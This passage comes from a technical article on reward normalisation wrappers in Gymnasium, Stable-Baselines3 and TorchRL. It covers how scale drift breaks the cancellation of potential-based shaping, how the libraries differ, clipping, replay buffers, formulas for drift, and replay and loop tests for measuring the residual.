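| Second | 1.99 | 0.245 | 0.495 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Third | 2.9701 | 0.647 | 0.804 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The agent therefore receives three different rewards for three identical events. Dividing each reward before updating the scale wouldn't help. With the starting variance of 1, the first reward would stay at 1, but the second would be divided by 0.0141 and become 70.7. lagom leaves the first reward unscaled because it would otherwise be too large. With the starting values above, that would give rewards of 1, 2.02 and 1.24.

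The scale keeps changing long after that, even though the reward stays constant. If the episode continues, the accumulator climbs towards 100, and this climb counts as variance, so the running scale rises to about 25.6 near step 325. The scale then falls because the accumulator has almost stopped moving, and it is about 7 by step 10,000.

The warehouse robot now starts training with a new wrapper and an empty battery. It charges to 10 and then drains to 0, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no task reward. The shaping terms are +9.9 and −10, and their discounted sum is zero. The wrapper divides the first by 0.0995 and the second by 5.05, so the agent receives +99.5 and −1.98, a discounted total of about 97.5. At the second step's scale a parcel is worth 1.98, so this one loop is worth about 49 parcels. Clipping the scaled rewards at ±10 reduces the total to about 8, or four parcels.

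Sparse rewards produce a similar jump later. Suppose the robot has no shaping and delivers its first parcel after 999 steps without reward. The running variance has fallen almost to zero by then, so the parcel's reward is scaled to about 31.6. Its raw size hardly matters, since a larger first reward raises the scale in proportion. The accumulator then decays slowly from 10, which keeps increasing the running variance. The reward for a second parcel 100 steps later is scaled to only about 5.1.

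Wrappers that run several copies of an environment at once compute a single variance from all the accumulators, so every copy has the same divisor. If eight copies all begin with a reward of 1, the first scaled reward is about 200 instead of 71, because eight identical values pull the variance estimate closer to zero than one does. If the copies begin with different rewards, the variance is realistic from the start. The shared divisor can also drift for one copy because of what happens in the others.

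An example in the Gymnasium documentation shows the effect of a moving divisor. It runs three copies of MountainCarContinuous, a standard test task, for 100 steps of random actions, with and without the wrapper and with the same random seeds. A constant divisor would multiply the mean and standard deviation of the reward by the same number, but the wrapper multiplies the mean by about 4.8, from −0.034 to −0.160, and the standard deviation by about 9.6, from 0.029 to 0.278.

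### Where the libraries differ

Gymnasium has two wrappers called NormalizeReward, one for a single environment and one for a vector of parallel copies. Stable-Baselines3 has one called VecNormalize. All three update the statistics before dividing the reward by $\sqrt{v + 10^{-8}}$. The small constant keeps the divisor from falling below 0.0001. If the scale only falls, this limits the total variation of $1/\sigma_t$ to 10,000, which is too large a bound to be useful. If the scale keeps rising and falling, the total variation can exceed 10,000.

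| | NormalizeReward, single | NormalizeReward, vector | VecNormalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator after the task ends an episode | Keeps the final reward | Keeps the final reward by default | Returns to zero |
| Accumulator after a time limit | Keeps everything | Keeps everything by default | Returns to zero |
| Clip on scaled rewards | None | None | ±10 by default |
| Switch that freezes the statistics | `update_running_mean` | `update_running_mean` | `training` |

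The first row comes from the order of operations when an episode terminates. Gymnasium's single-environment wrapper multiplies the old accumulator by zero and then adds the final reward, which is still there when the next episode begins. In the robot's four-step episode from the first section, the final shaping term was −7, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the next episode would start with −6.3 already in the accumulator. VecNormalize adds the final reward to the full accumulator, updates the variance, and divides the reward before setting the accumulator to zero.

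The vector wrapper's behaviour depends on how the copies restart. By default, a finished copy restarts on the step after its episode ends, and the wrapper leaves that step out of the statistics but does not clear the accumulator. If the copies restart within the final step, the wrapper does clear it. A manual reset also clears it, and a development version of Gymnasium limits the clearing to the copies that restart. These choices affect rewards only indirectly, by changing which numbers enter the variance, so two programs that both normalise rewards can give the same delivery different values.

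Like the clipping in DQN, the clip can break the cancellation even at a constant scale. If the scale is 0.5, for example, it changes the robot's scaled final shaping term from −14 to −10. Early in training, the clip does more good than harm, as the battery loop above illustrates. But ICLR Blog Track found no clear evidence that clipping rewards after scaling them helps learning in general.

When the scale is frozen, the wrapper still divides rewards by it but stops updating the running statistics. Gymnasium suggests freezing for evaluation, so that testing the agent doesn't alter those statistics. Freezing the scale during training is one of the repairs discussed later. A small difference between the libraries is that NormalizeReward keeps updating its accumulator while frozen, but VecNormalize does not.

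Restarting a training run can bring back the initial jump. Gymnasium warns that a newly created wrapper will not scale rewards correctly, and loading a trained agent with a new wrapper repeats the first three steps in the table. VecNormalize can save its running variance to a file but not its accumulator, so a restored run begins with the old scale and an accumulator of zero. Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog*, which runs to version 2.9.0 (June 2026), lists only one change to the scaled rewards themselves since early 2024, a conversion to 32-bit numbers.

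### The accumulator runs the wrong way for cancellation

According to a comment in Gymnasium's source code, using the accumulator instead of the reward "makes no sense but for backward compatibility, it is being kept". When rewards are shaped, the potentials don't cancel inside the accumulator, even if the divisor stays constant.

The potential of each state the robot passes through cancels in a return but not in the accumulator, because the two weight rewards differently. In a return, each reward has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before it, and the $\gamma$ in the shaping term exactly compensates for that. In the accumulator, later rewards have more weight. A state's potential is added with a factor of $\gamma$ when the robot arrives, then subtracted one step later, when it leaves, with a weight larger by $1/\gamma$. The subtracted term is therefore $1/\gamma^2$ times as large as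 the added one.

Let $S_t$ be the shaping part of the accumulator, starting from zero at the beginning of an episode. Collecting the terms for each state gives

$$S_t = \sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^{t-k}F_k = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma^2)\sum_{j=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-j}\Phi(s_j)$$

Without discounting, the last sum is zero and only the two end potentials remain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 2 per cent of each past potential is left over. The accumulator effectively sums over roughly the last 100 steps, so these remainders add up to about twice the average recent potential.

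In the four-step episode, where the charges are 6, 4, 9, 7 and 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the accumulator of shaping terms takes the values −2.4, 1.94, −0.95 and −7.86. If the robot never recharges and its potentials are 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the values are −2.4, −3.46, −5.21 and −5.69. The discounted shaping terms sum to −6 in both episodes, as they should, but the standard deviation of the four accumulator values is 3.56 in the first and 1.33 in the second. Recharging therefore changes the number that will divide the robot's later rewards, including those for parcels.

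The comment in the code is nevertheless too harsh. In a long stream of rewards whose statistics do not change over time, the covariance between two rewards depends only on how far apart they are, so a discounted sum of past rewards has the same variance as a discounted sum of future rewards. The accumulator is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how widely returns vary, and it is available at every step, whereas a return is known only after its rewards have arrived. The critic has to predict returns, so their spread is more relevant than the spread of single rewards.

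The same argument shows how shaping changes the scale of the task reward. In a continuing task with a bounded potential, shaping changes the return from $G_t$ to $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. If the statistics are steady, the running variance therefore approaches

$$\operatorname{Var}(G_t - \Phi(s_t)) = \operatorname{Var}(G_t) + \operatorname{Var}(\Phi(s_t)) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(G_t, \Phi(s_t))$$

Suppose the robot's unshaped returns have a standard deviation of 5, so a parcel worth 10 is scaled to 2. The robot's charge has a standard deviation of 3. If charge and return are uncorrelated, shaping raises the scale to $\sqrt{34}$, about 5.8, and the parcel's scaled reward falls to about 1.7. If their correlation is 0.6, the scale falls to 4 and the parcel's scaled reward rises to 2.5. Shaping therefore makes scaled task rewards larger when the potential predicts the return well and smaller when it predicts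 the return poorly.

A constant change of this kind would not affect the optimal policy, but the statistics shift during real training. The charges that the robot visits change as the policy does, so shaping both contributes to the drift and is affected by it.

Shaping can also steady the scale. In the sparse task, the scaled reward for the first parcel after 999 empty steps was 31.6. If the robot's charge had varied with a standard deviation of 3 over those steps, the shaping terms would have brought the running scale to about 3, and the parcel's scaled reward would have been about 3.3.

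### Rollouts keep old scales and replay buffers do not

The effect of drift within an episode on the agent also depends on when the reward is divided. PPO learns from rollouts, stretches of experience that it collects just before each update. In the loop that ICLR Blog Track sets out, the wrapper divides each reward before the program stores it, so the reward keeps the scale of the step at which the agent collected it. The settings for simulated robots use rollouts of 2,048 steps, which can contain 2,048 different divisors. PPO goes over each rollout ten times with the same scaled rewards, then discards it. The residual from the previous section applies here in full.

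Other algorithms keep their experience in a replay buffer, a large store from which they repeatedly draw random batches. The base class for these algorithms, in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.off_policy_algorithm*, gets the original reward from VecNormalize and stores it. In Diffchecker's copy of *stable_baselines3/common/buffers.py*, the function that draws a batch passes the stored rewards to VecNormalize, which divides them all by its current scale.

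Every reward in a batch therefore has the same divisor, whether the agent collected it a minute or a day ago. The initial jump mostly disappears too, because by default the algorithms collect 100 steps before they start learning. In the example with a constant reward of 1, the running scale is about 18 by then, so the first reward enters a batch as 0.055 instead of 70.7.

The current scale still changes between batches, and the critic needs time to follow. Suppose the critic has learned the shaped values at scale $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ and the next batch arrives at scale $\sigma_{\text{new}}$. Multiplying the new value target by $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ gives

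$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\big(V(s') - \Phi(s')\big)$$

Here $V$ is the unshaped value in raw units. This is the discount mismatch from the previous section, and it leaves an error of $\gamma(1 - \sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{old}})\Phi(s')$. If the scale has risen by 1 per cent, $\Phi(s')$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the error is about −0.1. Unlike the residual in a rollout, this error fades if the scale stops changing, because training on further batches brings the critic to the new scale.

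Whether the buffer stores raw rewards depends on which wrapper scales them. The base class checks only for VecNormalize. If the environment is wrapped in NormalizeReward instead, the base class receives rewards that are already scaled and stores them unchanged. A first reward of 70.7 can then stay in the buffer, which holds a million steps by default, and be sampled repeatedly long after the scale has settled.

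Some learners add up the rewards from several steps before they use the critic's estimate. According to its changelog, Stable-Baselines3 added a buffer for these $n$-step returns in version 2.7.0 (July 2025). The base class selects this buffer automatically when the user asks for more than one step and has not chosen another buffer, unless the environment's observations are dictionaries. It also supplies the buffer with raw rewards. If all $n$ rewards are divided by the same current scale, the intermediate potentials cancel, as they do over an episode with a constant scale.

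Dividing before or after the addition gives the same result here, but the position of the clip matters. Suppose there is no discounting and the scaled shaping terms are +15, −5, −5 and −5. They sum to 0, and clipping that sum at ±10 leaves it at 0. Clipping each term first turns the +15 into +10, so the sum becomes −5. Anyone who combines shaping with $n$-step returns should check the order in the version they use, or set the clip high enough that it never takes effect.

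### The evidence that made scaling common

The usual argument for reward scaling is based on scores in simulated robot tasks. Engstrom and colleagues wanted to know why PPO outperformed its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). They identified nine changes in the Baselines code for PPO that were missing from the TRPO code or barely described in the PPO paper. These included scaling rewards, clipping rewards, normalising observations, initialising the networks differently and lowering the learning rate over time.

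They trained PPO agents with every combination of the first four changes on their list, which include reward scaling, and searched for the best learning rate for each combination. This design can separate the effect of scaling from the effects of the other three changes. They concluded that PPO needs many of the changes to reach its published performance. An ICLR Blog Track post cites the paper for the finding that reward scaling can significantly affect performance.

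Their best-known table compares whole sets of changes. It gives average rewards on three tasks in which a simulated body must walk or hop forwards, and each average covers at least 80 trained agents.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the code-level changes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the code-level changes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
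| TRPO without them | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

The bundle raised PPO's reward by 17 to 20 per cent and TRPO's by 9 to 76 per cent. On every task, its largest effect exceeded that of switching between the two algorithms. But the table cannot show how much of the gain came from reward scaling, because the other changes were always switched on and off with it. The table also includes no agents trained with a well-chosen constant divisor, so it can't separate the benefit of a convenient reward size from any effect of a moving divisor.

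In the appendix, Engstrom and colleagues also searched over the code-level changes themselves for two variants, PPO without its clipped objective and TRPO with the added changes. The winning configuration for each variant on each of three tasks normalised the rewards in some way. Four of the six used the setting labelled "returns", which is the accumulator method. The other two, for the PPO variant on Walker2d and Hopper, used a setting labelled "rewards". These results support scaling of some kind more firmly than they support the accumulator, but the evidence is weak because the search results don't show how close the alternatives came.

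## Measuring how far the running scale drifts within an episode

The residual is small if the running scale barely moves during an episode. How far the scale moves depends on how much data it already summarises, how much the new data differ from the old, and how long the episode lasts. A short calculation gives the expected drift for the common estimators, which can be checked by logging the scale during training.

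### The drift rate of an all-time average

The wrappers in Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 give equal weight to every accumulator value since the start of training. Suppose training has run for $k$ steps in each of $N$ copies of the environment, so the running variance $v$ is computed from $kN$ values, and the next step adds $N$ more. Subtracting the running mean from each new value and dividing by the running scale standardises it. Let $m$ be the average of the squares of these $N$ standardised values. If the new values have the same mean and spread as the old ones, $m$ is about 1. If they have the same mean but twice the spread, $m$ is about 4.

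Apart from a tiny correction for the shift in the mean, the new variance is a weighted average:

$$v' = \frac{kN\,v + N\,mv}{kN + N} = v\,\frac{k+m}{k+1}$$

The variance changes by a fraction $(m-1)/(k+1)$. The scale is the square root of the variance, so it changes by about half that fraction. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the relative change is

$$\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sigma} \approx \frac{T(m-1)}{2k}$$

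With $T = 1{,}000$ and $m = 4$, the formula gives a 15 per cent rise in the scale over an episode that begins after 10,000 steps of training, but only 0.15 per cent over one that begins after 1,000,000. It slightly overstates large changes, and the exact rise in the first case is 12.8 per cent.

The scale can rise much faster than it can fall, because $m$ has no upper limit but can't be less than 0. The scale can therefore fall by at most a fraction of about $T/(2k)$ in an episode, which is 5 per cent after 10,000 steps.

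If the spread doubles at step 10,000 and then stays constant, $m$ rises to 4 and then falls as the running variance catches up. By step 20,000, $m$ is down to 1.6 and the drift to 1.5 per cent per episode. If the spread instead grows in proportion to training time, $m$ stays at 3, because the square of the current spread is always three times the average square so far.

### Parallel copies do not remove the drift

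The number of copies $N$ cancels in the formula because more copies add more old data to the running variance but also more new data at each step. The drift depends on the number of steps each copy has taken.

Robotics training often runs many simulated copies of a robot for relatively few steps each. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot with 4,096 copies, each taking 24 steps between policy updates, for 1,500 updates. The run produced about 147 million transitions, but each copy took only 36,000 steps. An episode could last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, so a full-length episode spanned about 42 updates, and each copy had time for only 36 such episodes. Thousands of copies are still common. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that simulates them on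 a single graphics processor, and *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) compares the speed and memory use of such frameworks with 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 copies.

The drift below is for 1,000-step episodes with $m = 4$, if an all-time running scale divides the rewards.

| Copies | Transitions so far | Steps per copy | Drift per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.15% |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 1.2% |
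| 1 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.0015% |
| 4,096 | 100,000,000 | 24,400 | 6% |
| 8,192 | 100,000,000 | 12,200 | 12% |

A practitioner who judges the age of the scale by the total number of transitions will therefore greatly underestimate the drift.

Parallel copies average out random jitter. Suppose the accumulator follows a fixed bell curve, so that $m$ is 1 on average but varies from step to step. After 10,000 steps of training, the sizes of the small rises and falls over 1,000 steps add up to about 5 per cent of the scale with a single copy and about 0.09 per cent with 4,096 independent copies, though the rises and falls largely offset each other. Averaging doesn't help with changes that affect all copies at once, such as a policy update, or with the shared growth of accumulators in copies that begin their episodes together.

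### An exponential average never settles

An exponential average gives each new step a fixed weight $\beta$. The same derivation gives a relative change in the scale of

$$\frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sigma} \approx \frac{T\beta(m-1)}{2}$$

The scale is as sensitive to new data at the end of training as it was near the beginning, because its sensitivity does not depend on the number of steps so far.

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, includes a normaliser for observations and rewards. PyTorch's *VecNormV2* gives its default decay rate as 0.9999, which corresponds to $\beta = 0.0001$ once the average has warmed up. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $m = 4$, the drift is again 15 per cent, or 13 per cent when calculated exactly. PyTorch also allows a decay of 1, which weights all data equally. This all-time average drifts at the same rate after 10,000 steps and more slowly after that, while the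 exponential average continues to drift at the same rate. For the earlier class, VecNorm, PyTorch lists a default decay of 0.99. With that decay, the scale adapts almost completely within the episode, so it doubles.

The exponential average keeps moving even when the reward distribution is fixed. Suppose a single copy of the environment produces independent rewards from a fixed normal distribution, and the code applies $\beta = 0.0001$ to the accumulator with $\gamma = 0.99$. Successive accumulator values are strongly correlated, so the average contains far fewer independent values than its 10,000-step memory suggests. However long training continues, the scale is typically about 5 per cent away from its long-run value and changes by about 2 per cent between the start and end of a 1,000-step episode.

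How far the scale drifts depends on how often the code applies the rate, as well as on the rate itself. *BYOL-Explore* (2022), a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts poorly, uses $\beta = 0.01$ but updates its statistics once per batch and divides the whole batch by the same number. With $m = 4$, the scale rises by about 1.5 per cent from one batch to the next. PopArt, which scales the critic's targets, updates once per rollout with a rate of 0.0003 in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018).

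*K-Score* (2026) similarly criticises running statistics because their behaviour depends on decay rates and window sizes, and this dependence becomes a problem when the policy changes the distribution of rewards. A slow decay rate reduces drift but leaves the scale out of date for longer.

### When the scale moves most

**A new or reloaded scaler.** The near-zero variance of a new wrapper, from the previous section, is mainly a problem with few copies or identical rewards. But the accumulator also starts at zero, and adding copies doesn't make it build up any faster. If many copies receive independent rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the running scale is 1 at the first step, 5.4 by step 100 and 6.9 by step 1,000, so it rises almost sevenfold within the first full-length episode.

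Restarting a run can easily repeat this rise. *Training with an RL Agent*, a tutorial for the robot-simulation framework Isaac Lab, includes a training script that can continue from a saved agent. With reward normalisation on, the script loads only the agent and creates a new VecNormalize, so the old critic receives rewards on a new scale. The script also sets no limit on the scaled rewards. It saves the running statistics at the end of training but not in its periodic checkpoints, because the checkpoint tool described in Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks* saves them only if the user sets `save_vecnormalize=True`.

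**The first large reward.** Schaul and colleagues say that an unusually large reward must enter the statistics before the agent learns from it, since the update could otherwise be enormous. This protects the update but makes the scale jump mid-episode. Suppose one copy has taken 10,000 steps, and a reward lifts the accumulator to 100 standard deviations above its mean. The scale immediately rises by 41 per cent. As the accumulator decays over the next few hundred steps, the scale climbs to about seven times its value before the reward.

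An extreme case occurs in the Atari game Asterix, where the score counter returns to zero at 1,000,000 and the agent receives this as a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt's scale, which follows recent data, made large jumps in this game and that the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Their method, which uses all-time statistics, kept the loss scale stable. The two methods also scale different quantities, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging rate. Neither agent used shaping.

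Gymnasium warns that its wrapper will not scale rewards correctly if the policy has changed recently. The spread of rewards can change greatly as the policy changes. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained a simulated humanoid by trying small random changes to its policy. The standard deviation of the episode rewards tended to grow during training, because a small change to a good policy can make the humanoid fall early and lose most of its reward. If the steps had not been divided by this standard deviation, they would have been about a thousand times larger at iteration 300 than at the start.

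That growth took hundreds of iterations and was measured on total rewards across episodes, so it doesn't give a drift rate within an episode. But even a tenfold increase in spread makes $m$ equal to 100. If that increase happened all at once after 1,000,000 steps, an all-time scale would rise by about 5 per cent over the next 1,000-step episode. If it happened after 24,400 steps, the scale would more than double over an episode of the same length.

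Exploration bonuses have a similar effect, because their size depends on what the agent has already learned. *RLeXplore* (2024) notes that their scale can vary significantly over time, and found that without normalisation, agents failed to explore with almost all of the bonuses it tested. Removing the running scale is therefore not always a practical way to avoid drift.

Many designers train in stages, starting with an easy version of the task and making it harder as the agent improves. Rudin and colleagues moved each robot to harder terrain when it succeeded, with stairs that rose from 5 to 20 centimetres. They removed this schedule when comparing total rewards, because a better policy would face harder terrain and earn less. After 500 updates, or 12,000 steps per copy, many robots had yet to master stairs and obstacles. With an all-time scale and $m = 4$, the drift at that point would be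 12.5 per cent per episode. The rewards probably change gradually, because each robot advances separately. Moving all copies to a new stage at once would probably cause a sharper rise.

### Logging the scale at every step

In Stable-Baselines3, a user can add a function, `_on_step`, that the training loop runs after every environment step. This function can read the running variance, `ret_rms.var`, from the VecNormalize wrapper. The square root of this variance is the scale that the wrapper has just applied. In Gymnasium's wrappers, the variance is `return_rms.var`.

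One log entry per rollout isn't enough, because the scale may rise and fall between entries. Two useful measures for each episode are the relative change in the scale from start to end and $\sigma_0$ times the total variation of $1/\sigma_t$. The same log should also include the potential $\Phi(s_t)$, the unscaled shaping term, and a marker for episode boundaries.

The log also provides an estimate of $m$. For an all-time average, the estimate is $2k$ times the relative change in the scale over one step, plus 1. If the estimate stays near 1, the formula predicts that the drift will keep shrinking.

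### Replaying an episode without the task reward

The log shows how far the scale moved, and a replay checks whether the code applies the shaping as intended:

1. Record an episode's starting state, actions and random seed, and save the wrapper's statistics.
2. Replay it with the task reward set to zero, so that only the shaping terms pass through the wrapper.
3. Add up the scaled terms using the learner's discount, and subtract the boundary terms $\gamma^T c_{T-1}\Phi(s_T) - c_0\Phi(s_0)$, where $c_t = 1/\sigma_t$.
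4. Compare this gap with the residual that the identity derived earlier predicts from the logged scales and potentials.
5. Repeat the replay with the statistics frozen.

In the four-step episode where the scale rose from 1 to 1.4 after step 0, the gap is 1.03. This matches the value the identity predicts, so the gap is entirely due to drift.

| Gap with frozen scale | Gap with moving scale | Meaning |
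|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The potentials cancel |
| Zero | Equals the prediction | Drift causes the gap |
| Zero | Differs from the prediction | The log misses a scale, or the clip removes part of a reward |
| Not zero | Any value | The code has a fault other than drift |

Even when the gap should be zero, rounding alone can leave about 0.00001 over 1,000 steps with 32-bit rewards of around 10. If a larger gap remains when the scale is frozen, likely causes are a different $\gamma$ in the shaping code, a non-zero potential at the end of the episode, or clipping.

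Setting the task reward to zero also changes the scale, because rewards for parcels no longer contribute to the running variance, so the prediction for the replay must use the scales logged during the replay. Finding the residual in the original episode requires dividing its shaping terms by the scales logged during that episode.

### Running a closed loop through every wrapper

For the loop test, a script drives the warehouse robot from an empty battery to a full one and back to its starting state, without delivering anything. The loop starts with an empty battery because that state's potential is zero, so the discounted shaping terms should add up to zero for any $\gamma$. The robot gains reward from the loop if the sum is positive and loses reward if it is negative.

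The rewards must pass through the same wrappers as in training, in the same order. Isaac Lab advises adding the learning library's wrapper last, because it changes how the environment's interface behaves. The test should read the rewards that the learner uses. For PPO, these are the rewards in the rollout, and for a replay buffer that stores unscaled rewards, they are the rewards in a sampled batch.

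The length of the loop also matters. Suppose the scale starts at 1 and rises steadily by 6 per cent over 1,000 steps. Without discounting, a loop in which the potential rises for 500 steps and falls for 500 leaves a net shaping reward of about 0.28, while a two-step loop leaves only about 0.0006. A short loop can detect a sudden jump in the scale, but detecting slow drift takes a loop about as long as an episode.

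With a new wrapper, the test measures the start-up jump in the scale instead of the drift at the stage of training under study, so it should start from saved statistics. The Stable-Baselines3 example code for loading these statistics turns off both updates and reward normalisation. That is sensible for evaluating an agent, but both must be on for this test, which would otherwise pass without measuring any drift.

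The test must also use the same number of copies as training. After training with 4,096 copies, the saved count is 100 million transitions. A test with one copy adds only one value per step, so its scale drifts 4,096 times more slowly than in training, by 0.0015 per cent per episode instead of 6 per cent. A better test sends one copy round the loop while the other 4,095 follow the current policy.

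### How clipping can mislead the test

The default clip at ±10 in Stable-Baselines3 can produce a gap even when the scale does not drift. In the earlier example with a constant scale of 0.5, clipping the final shaping term changes the discounted sum for the four-step episode from −12 to about −9.1.

The clip can also hide drift. Suppose the robot charges from 0 to 10 when the scale is 0.5 and drains back to 0 when it is 0.625, without discounting. The scaled terms are +20 and −16, which sum to 4. The clip reduces them to +10 and −10, which sum to zero, so the test passes even though the scale has risen by a quarter. A loop with a smaller change in charge would have shown the drift.

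Removing the task reward can change which rewards are clipped. At a scale of 0.5, a shaping term of −7 alone scales to −14 and is clipped. If the robot also delivers a parcel in that step, the task reward brings the total to 3, which scales to 6 and is not clipped. The first run should therefore set `clip_reward` to infinity to measure only the drift. A second run, with the task reward and the usual clip restored, can then show how many rewards reach the limit.

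## Judging whether the residual changes what the agent learns

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by two routes, each two steps long, with no discounting. The direct route earns a task reward of 1.0 on the second step, and the detour earns 0.9. The detour's middle state has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0. At a fixed scale of 1, the detour's shaping terms of +10 and −10 cancel, so the agent compares 1.0 with 0.9 and takes the direct route. Now suppose the running scale rises from 1 to 1.02 between the two steps.

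| Route | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1.0/1.02 = 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Detour | 10/1 = 10 | (0.9 − 10)/1.02 = −8.92 | 1.08 |

The detour now looks better by about 0.1, although it is still the worse route. Both task rewards arrive on the same step, so the scale shrinks them equally. The change in preference therefore comes entirely from the potential.

### The drift that flips a preference

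If the scale rises from 1 to $1 + d$, the agent prefers the detour when

$$10 + \frac{0.9 - 10}{1+d} > \frac{1.0}{1+d}$$

Multiplying by $1 + d$ and collecting terms gives $10d > 0.1$, so the preference flips once the drift exceeds 1 per cent. The same steps work for any two routes of this kind. If the worse route passes through a state whose potential is higher by $\Delta\Phi$, and its return is lower by $g$, it wins when

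$$\Delta\Phi \cdot d > g$$

Here $g$ is the action gap, the difference in return between the best action and the next best. A practitioner can therefore multiply the potential by the relative drift and compare the product with $g$, all in unscaled units. According to *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026), action gaps in deep reinforcement learning are often small, so minor changes in the estimated values can change the preferred action. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) found in experiments that the gap is central to how well an agent performs when it acts on approximate values.

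Only the difference in potential between the two routes affects the agent's choice. If the state halfway along the direct route had a potential of 8, the difference would be 2, and the preference would flip at 5 per cent. The direction of the drift also matters. A falling scale penalises the detour, which favours the right choice here but could lead the agent to reject a detour that was better.

Only the change in the scale while the agent holds the extra potential counts as drift. At the 6 per cent drift per episode calculated earlier for 4,096 simulated robots, a detour would have to keep the agent at a potential of 10 for about 170 steps to outweigh an action gap of 0.1.

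An action that ends the episode is a special case because the final potential is zero, so the difference in potential is the whole potential of the alternative. If the potential is the optimal value function, which Ng, Harada and Russell suggested as an especially good choice, the tolerable drift is roughly the action gap divided by the value of the state. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* uses nearly the same ratio, dividing the gap by the absolute average action value, and calls it the relative action gap. If this gap is 1 per cent, a drift of about 1 per cent could therefore cause the agent to make the wrong decision about ending an episode.

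*Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the gap shrinks in proportion to the time step, so a robot that acts 100 times a second has gaps about a tenth as large as one that acts 10 times a second. If the potential is smooth, $\Delta\Phi$ shrinks along with the gap, because two actions lead to states that lie closer together after a shorter time step. The potential itself doesn't shrink, so the ratio of potential to gap can become very large, but that ratio exaggerates the danger. The danger does grow with more frequent decisions if the potential jumps between neighbouring states, or if one of the actions ends the episode.

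### Shaping that leaks into the critic's error

An agent with a critic doesn't compare the totals of whole episodes. It judges its actions by TD errors, which combine a reward at the present scale with estimates that the critic learned at earlier ones. Suppose the critic has settled at scale $\sigma_V$, so that its estimate for state $s$ is $(V(s) - \Phi(s))/\sigma_V$, where $V$ is the true unshaped return. If the code divides the next reward by $\sigma_t$, the TD error is

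$$\delta'_t = \frac{r_t + F_t}{\sigma_t} + \frac{\gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) - F_t}{\sigma_V} = \frac{\delta_t}{\sigma_V} + (r_t + F_t)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} - \frac{1}{\sigma_V}\right)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the TD error without shaping or scaling. If $\sigma_t = \sigma_V$, shaping disappears from the error altogether. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove this for unscaled rewards and note that with VecNormalize it holds only approximately. The formula gives the size of the discrepancy. The shaping that leaks into the TD error is

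$$F_t\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t} - \frac{1}{\sigma_V}\right)$$

In the route example, a critic that has settled at scale 1 makes no error on the detour's first step. On the second step, its error is −10 × (1/1.02 − 1), or about +0.196. If the critic has already settled at 1.02, the same +0.196 appears on the first step instead. The critic's scale changes which step has the error, but the errors on the two steps add up to the residual in both cases.

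PPO usually adds up several TD errors before it judges an action. It estimates the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state, as

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta'_{t+l}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later errors lose weight. Write $c_t = 1/\sigma_t$ as before and $e_t = 1/\sigma_t - 1/\sigma_V$ for the mismatch with the critic. Grouping the leaked shaping by state, as in the derivation of the residual, gives

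$$-e_t\Phi(s_t) + \sum_{l \ge 1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \Phi(s_{t+l}) \left[(c_{t+l-1} - c_{t+l}) + \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\, e_{t+l-1}\right]$$

The first term is almost the same for every action in $s_t$, so it has little influence on which action looks best. The first part of the bracket is the drift between steps, which now loses weight faster because of $\lambda$. The second part, which is new, comes from the critic's lag and remains even if the scale has stopped moving.

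If $\lambda = 1$, the second part vanishes and the potentials cancel again at any constant scale. With a smaller $\lambda$, they cancel only partly. Suppose the critic has settled at a scale of 1, the scale has since risen to 1.02 and stopped, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The warehouse robot has an empty battery and can charge to 10. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the leak lowers the estimated advantage of charging by about 0.16 if the robot then keeps the charge for a long time, and by about 0.07 if it keeps it for ten steps. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses a single TD error, and the leak lowers it by about 0.19.

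The lag therefore makes charging look worse after the scale has risen, whereas the residual rewards the robot for holding a charge during the rise. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the critic follows the scale. The lag fades as the critic trains after a single jump, but it persists under steady drift. For example, if the scale rises by 6 per cent per 1,000 steps and the critic trails by ten rollouts of 24 steps, the mismatch stays near 1.4 per cent.

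The same problem arises whenever rewards change during training. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) describes agents whose rewards come from a network that is still learning. The agents' advantage estimates depend on values learned from earlier versions of that network, which may differ substantially from the current one.

### The case that the effect is harmless

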